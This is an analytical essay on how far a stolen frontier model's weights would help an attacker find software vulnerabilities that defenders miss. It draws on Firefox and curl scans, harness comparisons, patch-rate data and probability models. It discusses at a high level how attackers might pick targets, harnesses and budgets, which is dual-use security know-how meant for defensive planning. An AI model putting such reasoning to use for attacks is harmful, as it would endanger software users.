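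The engineers also described a change that may help against a thief more than any number of individual fixes. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser by default instead of repairing each case. The harness's logs later showed the models trying this route many times and failing. Anderson had hoped for a similar gain from a compiler that removes a whole class of bugs at once. After a change like that, it no longer matters whether the defender's and the thief's runs would have found the same bugs, because both will fail.

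### curl's quiet scan and busy summer

In May 2026 curl seemed to have very few bugs left to find. Stenberg received the results of a Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines, nearly all of curl's code. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* reports that the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that Mythos was perhaps "a bit better" than earlier models and that the excitement was mainly marketing. Developers had already fixed hundreds of bugs in curl with the help of other AI tools, and if few bugs remained after that, a new scan would be expected to find little.

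The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl update up to then. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* says that a community effort found them after the Mythos scan. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was presumably there when Mythos Preview scanned it. If all 18 were already present in May, and the model's single find was among them, its scan found about 6% of them, and others found the rest within weeks. This suggests that a single unproductive scan by a strong model is poor evidence that code is clean.

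| Release or scan | Confirmed vulnerabilities | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview scan, May | 1 | Other AI tools had already searched the code |
| Next release | 18 | Many people searched after the scan |
| curl 8.22.0 | 9 | The team took no reports in July |
| curl 8.23.0, October | 22 | The team released it two weeks early |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 5 of 45 reported | The team had raised its bar for "low" severity |

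The table's drop from 18 to 9 is weak evidence that flaws were running out, because the project wasn't accepting reports for a month of the 70 days before version 8.22.0. The next release fixed 22 flaws, even though the team had cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six.

The team had hurried because of one flaw, which Luna Tong of Anthropic found in September using the company's new scanning service for open-source projects. A malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed and, in rare conditions, run the attacker's code. It was the first curl flaw rated high severity since 2023. By then the code had been through the May scan and much of a long audit by AISLE, whose staff have found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group.

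Stenberg said in his October slides that new finds tend to be less serious and that the wave will probably slow down eventually. The November scan fits the first claim, because the five confirmed flaws were all low severity and another 36 of the 45 reports described ordinary bugs. One severe flaw in September doesn't overturn the pattern, but it shows that the most dangerous bugs aren't all found first, and a thief may need only one.

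The rate of finds had not slowed by the autumn. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, roughly a third of the total in its history, and Stenberg expected the high volume of reports to continue for at least several months. But the count will become harder to interpret because the team now dismisses more far-fetched reports as ordinary bugs. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities could therefore fall even if people find as many flaws as before.

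### Stronger models, more searching and new code

When a project keeps finding vulnerabilities after a big scan, the new finds may be bugs that took a stronger model to find, bugs that the earlier model would have found with more runs, or bugs that programmers have added since the scan. The difference matters to a defender who wants to know what a thief with the earlier model could have found.

| Cause of the new finds | Could a thief with the earlier model have found them? |
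|---|---|
| A stronger model | Perhaps not, or only with a great many runs |
| More searching | Yes, by making more runs |
| New code | Not at the time of the scan, but possibly after the next release |

The first two causes both contributed to Firefox's jump from 22 to 271. Mozilla credits more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and running them at scale. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 for two weeks, while Mythos Preview ran in a harness that Mozilla had spent weeks tuning to its own code. The older models also did well in that harness, accounting for around 37 of April's fixes. The twelvefold increase therefore overstates the difference between the models, though nobody has published results for either model under the other's conditions.

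New code can't explain why a scan finds a bug that is many years old. Mythos-era scans of Firefox found a 15-year-old bug in the code for form captions and a 20-year-old one in the code for transforming XML documents. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw more than 13 years old that its harness found in Chrome, which would have let an attacker who had taken over a web page's process read files on the user's computer. These examples show that old bugs remained in heavily searched programs. But companies choose their most striking finds to write about, so the examples can't be used to estimate what share of the bugs found were old.

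New code steadily adds bugs to any active project. The curl developers make 7 to 11 changes a day, or about 1,300 to 2,000 between the May and November scans. Many of those changes fix bugs, and a fix can introduce a new one. Each curl advisory lists the versions it affects, so someone could sort the year's 81 vulnerabilities into those that existed in May and those introduced later. Mozilla's published totals can't be sorted this way.

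New code limits how few vulnerabilities repeated scans can leave in a project. Suppose programmers add four vulnerabilities a month, and one run of the defender's model finds each existing vulnerability half the time. With one run at the end of every month, the number left settles at four just after each run and eight just before the next, and further years of monthly runs don't lower it. If the defender instead made four runs on every change before releasing it, only one new vulnerability would get through every four months on average (4 × 0.5^4 = 0.25 a month).

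Mozilla plans something of this kind. In May its harness still searched files and functions that people or automatic signals had singled out, but the engineers intended to have it scan each change as it entered the code. They expect that to work at least as well as scanning whole files. Scanning changes would apply Chauvin's dense sampling to a few lines at a time, where it takes the least compute, and before a thief has a released program to attack. Bugs already in the code would still need a separate search.

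### What falling counts would show

To find out whether the supply of vulnerabilities is running down, a project would have to search the same version of the code repeatedly, with the same model, harness and budget, and record how many new, confirmed vulnerabilities each run added. Each count would also estimate how many new vulnerabilities a thief with the same setup would have found in a single run at that point.

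A falling count would be good news, but the defender would need to look at how it falls. Here are two invented series.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Left for a thief who then makes 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each run adds 40% as many as the one before | 50 | 20 | 8 | 3 | about 2 |
| Run number t adds 50/t | 50 | 25 | 17 | 12 | about 160 |

Both counts fall by at least three-quarters in four runs. In the first series the defender has nearly finished, but in the second a determined thief would find more vulnerabilities than the defender has found so far. The second series follows Anderson's K/t rule, which fitted the Pillow scans, and Luna's new findings fell even more slowly. So a defender would see a sharp early drop even if there were a very long tail of vulnerabilities left to find.

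Neither Mozilla nor the curl team has published a series like this. Mozilla could produce one fairly easily by rerunning Mythos Preview on the version of Firefox it first searched, since its engineers say that swapping models in and out of their harness is trivial. Anthropic's scanning service is meant to return to the same projects at intervals, which sounds close to the right experiment, but as far as Stenberg knows, the company doesn't say exactly which model it uses or how often it rescans. So if curl's next batch is smaller than 45, he won't be able to tell whether the model has found most of what it can.

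Even if repeated scans with one model stopped finding new bugs, that result would apply only to thieves with the same model or a weaker one. If Opus 4.6 had stopped finding new bugs in Firefox in March, Mythos Preview could still have found many of its 271 in April.

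## How a thief's search can differ from the defender's

A thief can run a stolen model differently from the defender, choosing which programs to search, how much to spend on each, which harness to use and whether to train the model further. These choices change the number of runs or the chance that a run finds a given bug, so the two sides' lists of bugs can differ by more than the ordinary variation between runs. Defenders have advantages too, including access to source code and help from other defenders.

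### Spending everything on one program

Suppose a company has $1 million to search the 100 programs it depends on, and spends $10,000 on each. A thief with $100,000 can spend it all on one of those programs, ten times what the company spent there. With that tenfold gap, the company would miss at least half of the thief's findings, according to the curve fitted to Luna's runs.

How many more bugs a thief could find by spending more depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 12 core components of Windows, letting each agent write 3 million tokens (fragments of words) per component. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51 bugs in the first million tokens, 22 in the second and 43 in the third. xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1. Tripling the budget therefore raised Sol's total from 51 to 116, but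 Grok's only from 18 to 25.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses game theory to work out when an attacker should stop spending. The defender moves first, and the attacker then chooses how hard to search for a vulnerability. If the defender finds it at rate m and repairs it at rate μ, the attacker's best effort is

a = (1/r) × (√(v × r × m / (c × μ)) − m), or zero if this is negative

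Here v is what the vulnerability is worth to the attacker, c is the cost of effort and r is how productive that effort is. The attacker's effort falls to zero when m × μ reaches v × r / c. If a stolen model cuts c to a tenth, that threshold rises tenfold. To get back above it, the defender would have to both find and repair flaws about 3.2 times as fast. This assumes the attacker knows the defender's rates and calculates accordingly, but a real thief would mostly be guessing.

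Spending per target favours the thief, because defenders have to spread their money over everything a thief might attack.

### Picking the weakest target

Some code contains far more bugs than the rest. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, 186 of the 248 finds were in three of the 12 Windows components, all of which read disk images (files holding a copy of a whole disk). In those three components, about 33 of every 1,000 functions the agents read contained a reported bug, compared with about 3 in 1,000 elsewhere. Defenders can start with the worst code, as a thief might, but they can't ignore the rest.

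In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software that defenders can't reliably patch. Much of the software in connected devices, for example, has no security team.

Having many possible targets helps a thief even when each one is fairly safe. If each of ten programs has a 5% chance of containing a leftover bug, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). This helps a criminal who will take any victim much more than it helps a spy who has to break whatever software one particular ministry uses.

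### The same model with a different prompt

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, from October 2026, tested harness changes on a real product it calls Conduit. The researchers ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on about 150 TypeScript files. They counted a vulnerability only after an independent review and a working demonstration. The 48 runs found 265 vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs, and 38 of the 265 were each found by only one model.

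The researchers then varied the instructions for four of the models. The minimal prompt asked for a security review. The engineered prompt added a severity scale, a list of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. Another version also gave the model a map of which functions call which, made with the code-analysis tool CodeQL.

| Confirmed vulnerabilities per run | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code map |
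|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

The engineered prompt added between 6.5 and 41 vulnerabilities per run. Adding the map to that prompt helped only Gemma, the weakest of the four models, and lowered the averages of the other three. These results suggest that a thief or a defender with a crude harness could find fewer vulnerabilities than a good model is capable of finding.

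These averages don't show how many bugs would be left for a thief, and the study doesn't report how much the bugs found with different prompts overlap. But it reports that such maps shifted the models' findings from passwords exposed in logs towards flaws that let an attacker redirect a server's requests. The prompt experiments and a recheck of rejected reports also produced 65 confirmed bugs, including ordinary ones, that none of the 48 standard runs had reported.

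A thief can also tolerate more false alarms. The harness had each model recheck its own findings. Counting each run separately, the models kept 3,979 real bugs and discarded another 455 that were also real. Keeping everything would have yielded about 11% more real bugs, along with many more false alarms. Defenders could also keep everything, but unlike the thief they would have to sort through all the results.

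### Why harness effects are hard to read

Even two identical runs produce quite different lists of vulnerabilities. The study measures the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of findings on both lists divided by the number on either. Across the 24 combinations, the index ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. Both extremes came from models that found very little, and the other 22 combinations fell between 0.41 and 0.62. In those 22, one run shared 58% to 77% of its vulnerabilities with the other. So even with the defender's exact harness, 23% to 42% of the vulnerabilities a thief found in one run would be missing from the defender's run.

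A study can show that the harness changes which bugs a model finds only if the overlap between harnesses is clearly lower than the overlap between identical runs. The two identical runs of GPT-5.5 had an overlap index of 0.56. If two different prompts gave 0.50, most of the disagreement would be ordinary variation between runs.

The totals also vary between runs. With the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 found 88 vulnerabilities in one run and 72 in the other, a gap more than twice the 6.5 that the engineered prompt added. With the code map it found 78 and 82, which was ten fewer than with the minimal prompt in the first round and ten more in the second. If single runs have a standard deviation of about ten, reliably detecting a gain of 6.5 would take nearly 40 runs with each prompt. GLM-5.1's gain of 41 is much more convincing, since its totals rose from 36 and 25 to 81 and 62.

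The three stronger models found more bugs in the first round than in the second in 21 of 24 comparisons, which would happen by chance well under once in a thousand times. A change in the services running the models could explain the difference.

Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when they changed the tool that GPT-6 Sol used to read machine code. The model averaged 70 bugs per run with the free tool Ghidra and 85 with the commercial IDA Pro. But the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.97 to 1.93, so switching to IDA Pro could have made no difference or nearly doubled the number of bugs found.

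### Five searches of wolfSSL

Wu and colleagues compared complete setups on wolfSSL, an encryption library often built into small devices. They took an old version and collected the vulnerabilities its maker disclosed in the next three releases, 64 of which they could locate in the old code. A setup got credit for a vulnerability if it reported a problem in the function where the fix was later made.

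| Setup | Found, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E with gpt-5-mini | 33 |
| BugStone-E2E with gpt-5-mini and with Kimi-K2.5, combined | 35 |
| OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| Anthropic's open-source harness with Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Visa's harness with Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |
| At least one of the five setups | 43 |
| None of them | 21 |

The two setups with Claude Opus 4.8 most closely resemble a thief and a defender who have the same weights but different harnesses. If the defender used Visa's harness and the thief used Anthropic's, the defender would miss at least 12 of the thief's 15 finds. If they swapped harnesses, the defender would miss at most three of the thief's finds.

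A defender using both versions of BugStone-E2E would have done better, but would still have missed eight flaws that the other three setups found. Those three together found at least 22 flaws and at most 40, so the defender would have missed 20% to 36% of the flaws found by a thief who ran all three.

These figures are rough. Wu and colleagues used each setup's default settings, so the amount of effort may have varied widely. The two BugStone-E2E versions reported 103 and 70 findings, while OpenAI's harness reported 52 and the others at most 26 each. A longer list is more likely to include the right function for the wrong reason, although the automatic matching agreed with human judgments in 59 of 63 test cases. BugStone-E2E also gets its rules from flaws published up to 2026, which could include some of wolfSSL's own fixes.

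Four of the 21 flaws that no setup found were in hand-written assembly code and a header file, which none of the harnesses reads. A defender using one of those harnesses has no chance of finding these four, however many runs they make. A thief with the same model could find them by building a harness that reads such files. The model was also never shown most of the known Pillow vulnerabilities.

Whichever side has done more work on its harness has an advantage, but the thief can choose a harness after the defenders have chosen theirs. If defenders are known to rely on one public harness, the thief can use another.

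### Further training

A thief who has a model's weights can train it further, while most defenders rent a model through its developer's service and have much less freedom to change it. This gives the thief an advantage over those defenders, but not over the developer, which can also train the model and probably has more computing power and better data.

Finding vulnerabilities suits this kind of training because running a program gives an automatic score. *CyberDual* (2026) describes a contest that could train both sides. The attacking model scores if its demonstration still crashes the code after review. The reviewing model scores if its revised code builds and stops the crash without simply undoing the whole change. Successful attacks then become training material for the next reviewer. The researchers did not run this training, so no results show which side would gain more.

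Training can change which bugs a model finds easy. In the invented codebase, the thief's leftover bugs rose from 12 to 48 when all of the thief's easy bugs were hard for the defender. A little extra training on the same weights would probably have a much smaller effect. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) warns that a defender with a public model may be no match for an attacker with a privately developed one.

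### Source code

A software company can search its own source code, while a thief attacking a closed-source product usually has only the machine code that customers receive. For open-source software, both sides have the source code.

Anderson proved in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under certain assumptions, hiding the source from everybody does not improve security. Suppose that working without source makes every bug λ times as hard to find. Attackers slow down by that factor, but so do the program's testers, who leave more bugs behind, and the two effects cancel out.

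They don't cancel if only the defender has the source, because each of the thief's runs then does 1/λ as much searching. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. Under his K/t rule with K = 20, the thief was left about 14 bugs when both sides made equal numbers of runs. With λ = 4, the number falls to 20 × ln(1 + 1/4), or between four and five.

Anderson's theorem assumes many independent bugs, found at random and fixed immediately. His example of what can happen when bugs are related is the security processors that protect bank PINs. Few outsiders looked at them until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

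AI seems to be reducing the protection that hidden source code provides. Carlini and colleagues found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems by having Claude Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from machine code and search it. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built a specialised harness that found all 64 vulnerable entry functions in a set of Windows components, while standard agents missed up to 15.

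Information about the program still affects how many bugs a model finds. GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer bugs when Kim and colleagues removed the labels that name a program's functions, and 67% fewer when they instead took away the main tool for reading machine code. Neither test compares the same model with and without source code, so neither gives a value for λ.

Having the source also doesn't mean a company will find and fix the bugs. The agents' tests found 146 previously unknown bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the agents had searched, even though Microsoft had the source throughout. Some of the bugs may have been too minor to fix quickly, since 70 of the 248 finds in the main comparison were plain crashes.

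### An earlier start and shared repairs

A developer can start searching with a new model before anyone has a chance to steal it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, maintainers had already patched the example flaws it described. But a thief can catch up on the searching quickly. Kim and colleagues' searches took about 20 hours each on average, and a thief with enough machines could run many at once. The lasting benefit of an earlier start is the repairs defenders make before the theft.

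Defenders can also combine their searches. If 50 companies each run the model once on the same library and report what they find to the maintainers, the library has had 50 runs. Under the K/t rule with K = 20, a thief making ten runs would find about 48 bugs that a single company's run had missed, but only about 4 that all 50 runs had missed. The companies would probably also use different harnesses, so together they would catch flaws that any single harness misses. On wolfSSL, all five setups together found 43 of the flaws, while the best single setup found 33.

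Schneier says this pooling spreads the cost of defence. Attackers can also spread their costs by using one flaw against many victims, but they have less reason to share, because each extra user of a secret flaw makes it more likely to be discovered.

A fix also protects everyone who installs it, including people who did no searching. Only one defender has to find the thief's flaw, which gives widely used software an advantage over obscure programs, provided its maintainers can keep up with the bug reports. In his example of Paddy and Brian, Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many reports that the company would start ignoring him.

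### When one bug is enough

Suppose a thief finds 100 vulnerabilities and the defender has already found and fixed 95% of the kind the thief finds. On average, five remain. The chance that none remains is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The defender would need to have fixed 99.3% for an even chance of leaving the thief with nothing, and 99.95% for a 95% chance.

This calculation assumes that the defender has a separate 95% chance of covering each bug. But misses can come in groups, such as when a harness skips a file, or when the model's verdicts within a batch tend to change together, as they did on Pillow. If the 100 bugs came in 20 groups of five, and the defender always covered or missed a whole group, an average of five bugs would still remain, but the chance that none remained would rise to 36% (0.95^20). When the defender did miss something, about eight bugs would remain for the thief on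 average.

The calculation also assumes that any bug the defenders miss is enough for an attack. If only ten of the 100 could serve the thief's purpose, the defenders would have a 60% chance of finding all ten (0.95^10).

### When an attack needs several bugs

Many systems have more than one layer of defence. For example, an attacker who takes over part of a browser may still need a second flaw to escape its sandbox. Suppose the thief finds ten flaws in each of two layers, and the defender has an independent 90% chance of having covered each flaw. The chance that a given layer has at least one leftover flaw is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance that both do is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%.

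| Share the defender covers | One layer open | Two layers open | Four layers open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 42% | 18% |
| 95% | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

Better coverage helps more when there are more layers. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% makes a one-layer attack about seven times less likely to be possible, and a two-layer attack about 46 times less likely.

The table assumes that flaws are independent, both within each layer and between layers. If the defender's harness has the same blind spot in both layers, an opening in one makes an opening in the other more likely. In the extreme case, the 42% would rise to 65%.

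Carlini and colleagues report that their model, Mythos Preview, found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any into a working remote attack because other layers of defence blocked it. It did take full control of Linux from an ordinary user's account by combining two to four flaws, and one of its browser attacks combined four. Carlini and colleagues expect defences to become weaker if they only make an attack tedious, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They still recommend defences that create a hard barrier.

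*The worst truism in information security* argues against treating defence as a search for every vulnerability, since defenders can also make attacks less worthwhile by detecting and responding to them. Even a thief with an unpatched bug in every layer has to avoid being noticed. If an attack takes four steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one, the thief goes unnoticed only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

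## When a shared find still leaves the thief a usable bug

A thief can keep using a bug that the defender has also found until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. The calculations so far have mostly skipped these steps. Including them means multiplying three shares:

usable share = 1 − (share the defender finds × share fixed × share installed)

The first share is the overlap, meaning the share of bugs on the thief's list that defenders also find. The second is the share of those shared bugs that get a correct fix, which requires someone to report the bug first. The third is the share of affected computers with the fix installed.

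If the defender finds 80% of the thief's bugs, maintainers fix 90% of those, and users install 70% of the fixes, the share blocked is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 50.4%. Averaged over bugs and machines, about half of the thief's finds are still usable. A criminal who will take any victim does better than this average, because even a bug with a released fix still works on the 30% of machines that haven't installed it.

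The product can't exceed the smallest of the three shares. In this example, a perfect search would only lower the usable share from 50% to 37%.

### Few fixes so far

In late May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, and that they had patched 75 (14%). It had confirmed another 827 that it hadn't yet reported. Anthropic said the patch count was low because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down.

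Anthropic (2026) has since updated its public dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity. A mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026) preserves the corresponding figures for May.

| All severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The age of the reports no longer explains much of why so many flaws are unpatched. By November, the 1,596 flaws reported before late May were more than five months old, yet even if all 629 patches had been for them, only 39% would have been patched. False alarms explain some of the gap, because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Even if all the patches had been for the 1,862 flaws that outside firms checked first, though, the share would be only 34%.

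Anthropic also reported in May that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that already had a patch, it is too low, just as averaging only the dead flaws in the RAND study would have given too short a lifespan.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, takes a harsher view. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, with only 15 added since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces the 217 to the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The higher count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. About 31,600 of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, so VulnCheck's ratio is a poor measure of how maintainers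 respond. It is more relevant to a stolen model, because a thief can use a real flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. Even counting all 629 fixes, maintainers had patched under 2% of what the models had flagged.

VulnCheck also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws during the wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding, so the jump isn't evidence that outsiders found the same bugs. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Anthropic's models have evidently found many bugs more than once, although some repeats may come from one search that described a bug twice.

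KIberblick runs its own small bug-finding project and reports that 80% of its 120 finds, spread over 15 projects, now have fixes. Its average of eight finds per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports from one sender doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. KIberblick credits its practice of checking every find and sending maintainers a reproducible demonstration. It may also have picked more responsive projects or given them more time.

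Mozilla did much better than the open-source average, fixing 271 flaws in one Firefox release. It was searching its own code, so it didn't have to wait for outside maintainers. Anthropic gives the same explanation for how businesses using Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla's figure counts only fixes, so it doesn't show what share of the model's finds Mozilla had fixed.

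### Do AI-written patches work?

Maintainers who are short of time may let a model write the fix. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for 1Password, a password manager company, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They chose six severe, recently disclosed flaws in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel, each of which had required changes in several places to fix. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to fix each flaw 540 times, using prompts that varied in accuracy. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't change the program's normal behaviour. The same two models graded the patches.

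1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26.0% of LLM-written patches succeeded. Another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed something unrelated, and the remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The models succeeded 31% of the time with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance.

A patch that breaks a feature can still stop a thief, so 46% is the more relevant figure here. But more than a third of the patches in that 46% were fragile. They blocked one route to the dangerous code but left the code in place, so a different input might still reach it.

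Trail of Bits, a security firm, replied that the benchmark was misleading. According to the summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), the firm objected that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. In Trail of Bits' review, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the test. The firm calls that figure far too generous, because a patch can block one exploit without fully repairing the bug.

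1Password's 26% is the share of patches that fully repaired a complex flaw without side effects, averaged over good and bad instructions, while Trail of Bits' 86% is the share that stopped one known attack. A thief who found the flaw independently may trigger it another way, so the 86% overstates how many of these patches would stop a thief.

Both companies had a stake in the argument. The 1Password paper criticizes two patches from an OpenAI programme in which Trail of Bits was a partner. Hussain (2026), a former Trail of Bits employee, writes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that all three of the 1Password paper’s authors had previously worked there too. Hussain also found arithmetic errors in the 1Password paper.

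flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the study compares the models' 26% with nothing. In the only two codebases where the paper lets readers check a human fix, the first human fix was also defective. Two cases can't establish a human success rate, but they are a reason not to assume that human fixes always work.

Models did better in other tests than in 1Password's. Wheeler reports that AI agents correctly fixed roughly half of the 213 C and C++ flaws in PatchBench. The best agent fixed 59%, and no agent fixed 67 of them. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found that the best setups correctly patched about 45 of 63 flaws in early 2026, up from 33 with a 2025 model. These results are probably a better guide to ordinary flaws than 1Password's six hard cases, and newer models may well do better. No developer had reviewed the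 patches in these tests. Review would catch some of the bad ones, but it would take up maintainers' already scarce time.

### A fix also reveals the flaw

When maintainers publish a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system the fixes for 100 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, and it reproduced more than half of the flaws. Reproducing a flaw is only a step towards a working attack, but it gives the attacker a starting point.

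Researchers customarily wait about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details, to give users time to update. In open-source software, this wait delays only the explanation, because the corrected code is already public. Pu and colleagues note that a Linux fix often takes dozens of days to get from the main version of the kernel to the versions people use.

The formula leaves out this harm because it counts only the bugs the thief found. Suppose defenders publish fixes for 200 flaws, and the thief had found 80 of them. The thief can now learn about the other 120 and use them against anyone who hasn't updated. Rescorla called this damage C_pub. But it adds little to the value of a stolen model, because an attacker with an ordinary model can read the same fixes.

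### Getting fixes onto machines

Data on how many users install fixes are incomplete. The 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual industry survey cited by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, and took a median of 43 days. Organizations have more reason to hurry with these flaws than with most others. But an organization that has updated nearly all its machines may still not count as having fully dealt with a flaw, so the share of machines with the fix could be well above 26%.

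*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in data from 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. This alarming figure is less informative than it seems, because a backlog fills up with old flaws even at a diligent firm. If a firm learns of 100 flaws a month, fixes 90 immediately and never fixes the other 10, then after three years about 92% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old.

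The table below applies the formula to some of the measured values. The 80% for the defender's search is assumed, and is close to the highest overlap measured between two runs of one model. The 95% in the last row is also assumed.

| Case | Found | Fixed | Installed | Usable by the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source reports, with the DBIR's installation rate | 80% | 12% | 26% | 97% |
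| The same, with a perfect search | 100% | 12% | 26% | 97% |
| The same, if everyone installed every fix | 80% | 12% | 100% | 90% |
| A company that fixes all its finds and updates users automatically | 80% | 100% | 95% | 24% |

The 97% is a rough figure because its inputs describe different sets of flaws. It also reflects only the current situation, and the share of flaws fixed should rise as maintainers work through recent reports. But a better search hardly helps while so few flaws have fixes.

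Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, "assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". Mozilla's quick release met at least the first half of that condition, but most of the open-source projects that Anthropic had reported bugs to did not. In a later post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the findings had patches.

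Attackers don't use most of the flaws available to them. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. This is some reassurance about published flaws, but it is weak evidence about a thief with secret ones, because victims may never notice those attacks.

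### Before, during and after patching

The value of a stolen model also depends on when it is stolen. In a made-up example, the thief's copy can find 100 flaws, and a full search by the defenders would find 80 of them.

| Time of theft | Found by defenders | Fixed | Installed | Flaws the thief can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before defenders search | 0% | – | – | 100 |
| During patching | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80 |
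| After most users install the fixes | 80% | 95% | 95% | 28 |

A thief who steals the model before defenders have searched can use every flaw the model finds. Defenders can start searching too, but the thief may need only a day or so to find a flaw, while maintainers take weeks to fix one and users take longer to install the fix. A later fix doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who has already used the flaw to get in.

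During patching, the defenders know about most of the thief's flaws but have fixed few of them. Raising the overlap from 80% to 100% would take away only five more of the thief's flaws, while doubling the share fixed would take away 20. The thief doesn't know which flaws will be fixed next, so they have a reason to attack soon. Defenders who learn of the theft should first fix the dangerous flaws that turned up in many of their own runs, because the thief's copy will probably find those too.

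The developer's list of unfixed flaws is also a target. As of November 2, Anthropic had reported 4,458 findings for which it knew of no patch, and it had others it hadn't reported. Until the disclosure period ends, its public ledger identifies each finding only by a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. A thief who copied the private list along with the weights could skip much of the searching. Stealing the list would resemble the Shadow Brokers' theft from the NSA.

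Overlap matters much more once most users have installed the fixes. Of the 28 flaws in the last row, the defenders never found 20. The other eight or so remain usable, on average, because some fixes are missing, defective or not installed. A perfect search by the defenders would cut the total to about 10. The thief can still attack devices that no longer get updates, and can search each new release as it comes out.
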